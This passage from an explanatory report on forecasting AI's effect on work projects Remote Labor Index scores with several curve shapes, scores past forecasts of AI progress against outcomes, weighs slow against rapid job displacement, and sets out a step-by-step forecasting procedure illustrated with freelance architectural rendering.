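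A high automation rate is worse news for a freelancer who only makes renders than for the architect who hires her. Forecasters can't see this difference in exposure indices or benchmark scores unless they also know which tasks each person's job combines.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that automation has benefited the whole economy mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that in the United States, capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their model of the future, in which the tasks still done by people slow growth even when AI automates much of the production of goods and ideas. It also describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

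### When will AI complete half of the projects?

Mazeika and colleagues reported a top score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% about eight months later. Extending a line through these two scores may not reliably predict when a score will reach 50%.

In a straight-line projection, the score rises by 1.66 percentage points a month. It would gain the remaining 34.2 points in about 21 months and reach 50% in spring 2028.

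A straight line eventually passes 100%, though, which a success rate can't do. A common alternative is to assume a constant change in the log-odds, which means the odds grow by the same percentage each month. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They rose from 1 to 39 (a 2.5% success rate) to about 1 to 5.3 (15.8%) in eight months, which is a 7.3-fold increase, or 28% a month. At that pace, they would reach 1 to 1, a 50% success rate, in just under seven months, in January 2027.

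The November score makes it possible to check both curves, along with the three-month doubling that Hinchcliffe warns against projecting.

| Curve through the first two scores | Predicted score, early November 2026 | Date for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | About 23% | Spring 2028 |
| Constant change in log-odds | About 35% | January 2027 |
| Constant doubling time | 40% to 42% | December 2026 |

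Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The doubling curve came closest to predicting this score, but one good prediction doesn't show that the curve has the right shape, and it would pass 100% in March 2027, which is impossible.

Each of these curves fits two points exactly, so we can't choose between the dates from the scores alone. Sampling error widens the range further. The log-odds curve reaches 50% in October 2026 if we use the low end of the October interval and the high end of the July one, and in November 2027 if we use the opposite ends.

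The setup also changed between the two rounds, which makes the projected dates less certain. If the July software, time limit and critic would have doubled the October score to 5%, the log-odds projection moves from January to May 2027, and the straight-line projection moves to August 2028. The doubling is a guess, because nobody has published a score for a 2025 system in the July setup.

If we redraw the curves through the July and November scores instead, both the straight line and the log-odds curve reach 50% in December 2026. A single new result has moved the straight-line date more than a year earlier. The score may well pass 50% soon, but progress could slow if most of the remaining projects need skills that AI companies find hard to train, such as transcribing music.

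### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but so far they have correctly predicted that it would have little effect on total employment.

In early 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave a median forecast of about 30% for the end of the year, and a one-in-three chance of a score of 40% or more. The 41.3% score was therefore higher than they expected, but not very surprising. The market will use official releases from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, so a score that only Anthropic reports might not count.

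In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
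|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at an 80% success rate, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
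| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | No large effect (most forecasters, including Todd) | No large effect |

Todd attributes part of his error to assuming that scores rise in a straight line. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

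The last row of the table fits cautious forecasters' expectation of small economic effects, but they expected those effects from weaker AI than the world actually got. Either employment responds less to AI's abilities than they thought, or the response takes longer. These explanations lead to opposite forecasts for 2028, and the national figures aren't yet enough to tell which is right.

Most longer forecasts are too recent to score. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but expected GDP to grow only 2.5% a year and labor force participation to fall slightly, which an aging population could explain. The experts forecast growth of about 4% if AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people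 at many cognitive and physical tasks.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) surveyed a panel whose average unemployment forecast was 4.37% for December 2026 and 4.38% for June 2027. The official rate had fallen to 4.03% by November, so the forecast looks too pessimistic for now. This is weak evidence about the panel's view of AI, because unemployment depends on many other things.

Businesses expect AI to have a small effect on staffing. S&P Global found that the share of businesses that had cut staff because of AI in the past year was 5 percentage points larger than the share that had added staff because of it. Businesses expected that gap to be 2 points in the next year. These figures count businesses rather than workers, so a bank that cuts 1,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that cuts one. In *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, the consulting firm Forrester expects disruption to grow but sees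 no imminent "job apocalypse".

### Slow or rapid displacement?

The argument that AI will displace workers slowly depends on the later steps of the chain. Employers still need people to check and correct AI's work, since no model met Epoch AI's employee standard when Hong tested the leading ones in November. Most businesses aren't aiming for full autonomy, and some recent surveys collected by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show that AI use at work has fallen.

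The Lab also tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the whole US economy, such as faster productivity growth. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two was the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital, but that share was already rising long before chatbots.

The case for rapid displacement starts with how fast AI is improving. Besides the tenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index since February, the top score on APEX-Agents has risen from 30% to 75.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists the higher score for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor revised the test between the two scores, so not all of that rise is progress. But the tasks come from banking, consulting and law, where labor is expensive and automating it would save a lot of money.

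Adoption could also speed up suddenly. Once AI's success rate on one kind of project passes the break-even rate, every client with similar costs can save money by using it. That kind of project could therefore go from almost no automation to a great deal within a year, even if the models improved steadily.

In the 2025 experiment with professionals, on tasks that needed no outside actions, people without AI scored an average of 3.52 out of 7, and people with AI scored about 4.35 however good their model was. The best models scored over 6 alone. An employer also has less reason to keep people involved if they make the best models' work worse. But these were short tasks with clear instructions, and on Epoch's longer tasks people would have had to correct every output.

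*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, shows what happens if AI's abilities keep growing. It assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises with the computing power behind it, until AI can do every economically relevant task. Its developers chose this assumption for simplicity and note that the model would accept any other, so their scenario isn't independent evidence that automation will be rapid.

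Over the next year or two, displacement is more likely to be rapid for freelancers who sell finished files from clear briefs, because clients can stop hiring them immediately and AI is improving fastest at their kind of work. Most employees are more likely to be displaced slowly, since their jobs combine many tasks and their employers change slowly. Young people looking for their first office job are an exception, because employers can reduce hiring without reorganizing anything. The evidence is too weak to favor either rapid or slow displacement in forecasts for 2030.

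### A procedure for making a forecast

1. **State the unit.** "AI will automate 40% of work" could refer to projects, hours, wages or jobs. A forecast that someone can check later might concern, for example, the hours that clients pay freelancers for architectural rendering in the last quarter of 2027, compared with the same quarter of 2026.
2. **Correct for the setup.** Use scores from the setup that clients will have. If the older scores in a trend come from a weaker one, estimate what they would have been or leave them out.
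3. **Correct for coverage.** Apply the score only to the share of the work that resembles the test, and estimate the rest separately.
4. **Give a range for every step.** Include the steps that no measure informs, because leaving out demand amounts to assuming that lower prices never bring in new customers.
5. **Name the observations that would change the forecast.** Do this before the new results arrive.

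The table applies this to the rendering example. The numbers are illustrative, and we assume for simplicity that AI does none of the work the test doesn't cover.

| Step | Low loss | Middle | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in projects that resemble the test | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of those that AI can complete | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those worth automating | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of clients who adopt AI for them | 10% | 25% | 50% |
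| Hours that AI takes over | 0.8% | 5.4% | 22.4% |
| Share of those hours that new demand restores | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Fall in paid human hours | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The full range is probably too wide, because the steps are unlikely to all be low or all be high. They may partly move together, though, since better AI is also more likely to be worth using. The forecast depends most on demand and adoption. With every other step at its middle value, the fall in paid hours ranges from 0% to 5.4% depending on demand and from 1.3% to 6.5% depending on adoption, but only from 2.2% to 4.3% depending on the share of projects that AI can complete. Good data on how clients use AI and respond to lower prices would therefore narrow this forecast more than greater precision in the Remote Labor Index score.

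Several observations should lead the forecaster to change these numbers:

- If an older model scores much higher in the newest setup, AI has improved more slowly than the published scores suggest, and the forecast for its future ability should come down.
- If a model meets Epoch's standard on most tasks, the forecaster can apply high success rates to more of what employees do.
- If the share of AI projects that aim for full autonomy rises well above 22%, the adoption figures should go up.
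- If the price of renders falls and clients' total spending on them rises, the elasticity of demand is above 1, and new orders may restore most of the lost hours.
- If people who leave rendering soon earn as much in other work, a fall in rendering hours does them less harm than the forecast implies.

Reported working hours may be slow to fall when AI reduces the amount of labor needed. Forecasters on Metaculus point to "dark leisure", the time employees spend at work without working after AI has shortened their tasks. An office could need a fifth less labor while everyone still reports a 40-hour week, until the employer notices or has to cut costs.
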